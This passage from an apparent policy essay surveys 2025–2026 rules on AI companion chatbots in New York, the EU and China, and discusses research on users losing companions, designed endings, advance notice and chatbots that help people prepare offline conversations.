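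New York's law on AI companions took effect on 5 November 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025) describes its transparency and safety provisions as similar to California's, so it acts on the same two steps. But its regular reminders cover adults as well as minors, so researchers could compare adults who use the same app in the two states, unless the company shows the same notices nationwide. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note that since 2 August 2026 the European Union has required companies to ensure that people know when they are talking to an AI. This requirement also acts on the second step, and their experiment suggests that it will change little for people who already know.

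China regulates the emotional relationship more directly, through interim measures on human-like interactive services that came into force on 15 July 2026. The measures define these as services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication to provide continuing emotional interaction, according to the law firm City-Yuwa's translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). They include safety assessments, steps against addiction, and stronger protection for minors and elderly users, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026).

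Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI* (2026) describes an earlier draft that proposed notices that the user was talking to an AI, alerts after two hours and ways to leave. Identity notices act on the second step, while duties to prevent addiction and let people leave act on the last step and on the product design that, on the incentives view, is to blame. Most social use in the British survey took place on general-purpose assistants, so a rule whose definition covered only dedicated companions would miss much of it.

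### Planned endings

A reminder or session limit does not help someone whose companion has just changed or closed. Protective rules can also cause such losses. *“Death” of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) reports that when Character.AI banned users under 18 from open-ended chat, some called it "absolute hell". The researchers supported the ban but wrote in early 2026 that no major companion platform had designed a deliberate ending.

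The researchers analysed about 800 posts, mostly from five Reddit forums, in which people described losing or leaving a companion. People who had chosen to leave tended to find more closure. One user's companion had helped them realise that they were transgender and come out, and they left because they wanted to live that life offline. People who thought a change was reversible often got stuck trying to undo it. One person kept loading old conversations and letters into a chatbot while expecting the companion to "glitch, and die again".

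That case complicates the idea that companies should let users take their histories with them. A portable history protects people from depending on one company, and some users do rebuild a companion elsewhere. But it can also keep someone trying to recover a companion they can't get back. If companies said clearly what has changed and whether the old version will return, it would help users tell whether they are rebuilding a companion or trying to recover one that is gone.

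Poonsiriwong and colleagues designed prototypes in which the companion is a cloud with a limited life. After the user has reached out to a friend, the cloud might suggest ending the relationship, then review what the user has practised. This could work for someone who is ready to leave. People who lose a companion unexpectedly are probably less ready than those who choose to leave, so a designed farewell may not give everyone the same closure. Some users could also take the suggestion as a rejection.

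Advance notice is a more modest remedy that addresses the third step of the argument. No company can guarantee that a companion will always be there, but it can promise a month's warning and keep that promise. On the incentives view, companies might hesitate because an app that makes leaving easy will probably lose some paying customers. A legal duty would apply to its competitors too.

A companion chatbot can start helping users leave long before it shuts down. Liu and Ishfaq (2026), in *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?*, asked 17 young Americans to imagine how a responsible chatbot would help with emotional problems. Participants wanted it to prepare them for difficult conversations and give them words or information to take to the other person. One described asking an AI how to raise a subject without upsetting someone, and how to end the conversation if necessary. The sample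 was small and the chatbots were largely imaginary, but Dunn's experiment also suggests that such preparation can help. The grieving woman, for example, might work out what to say to her brother and then phone him.
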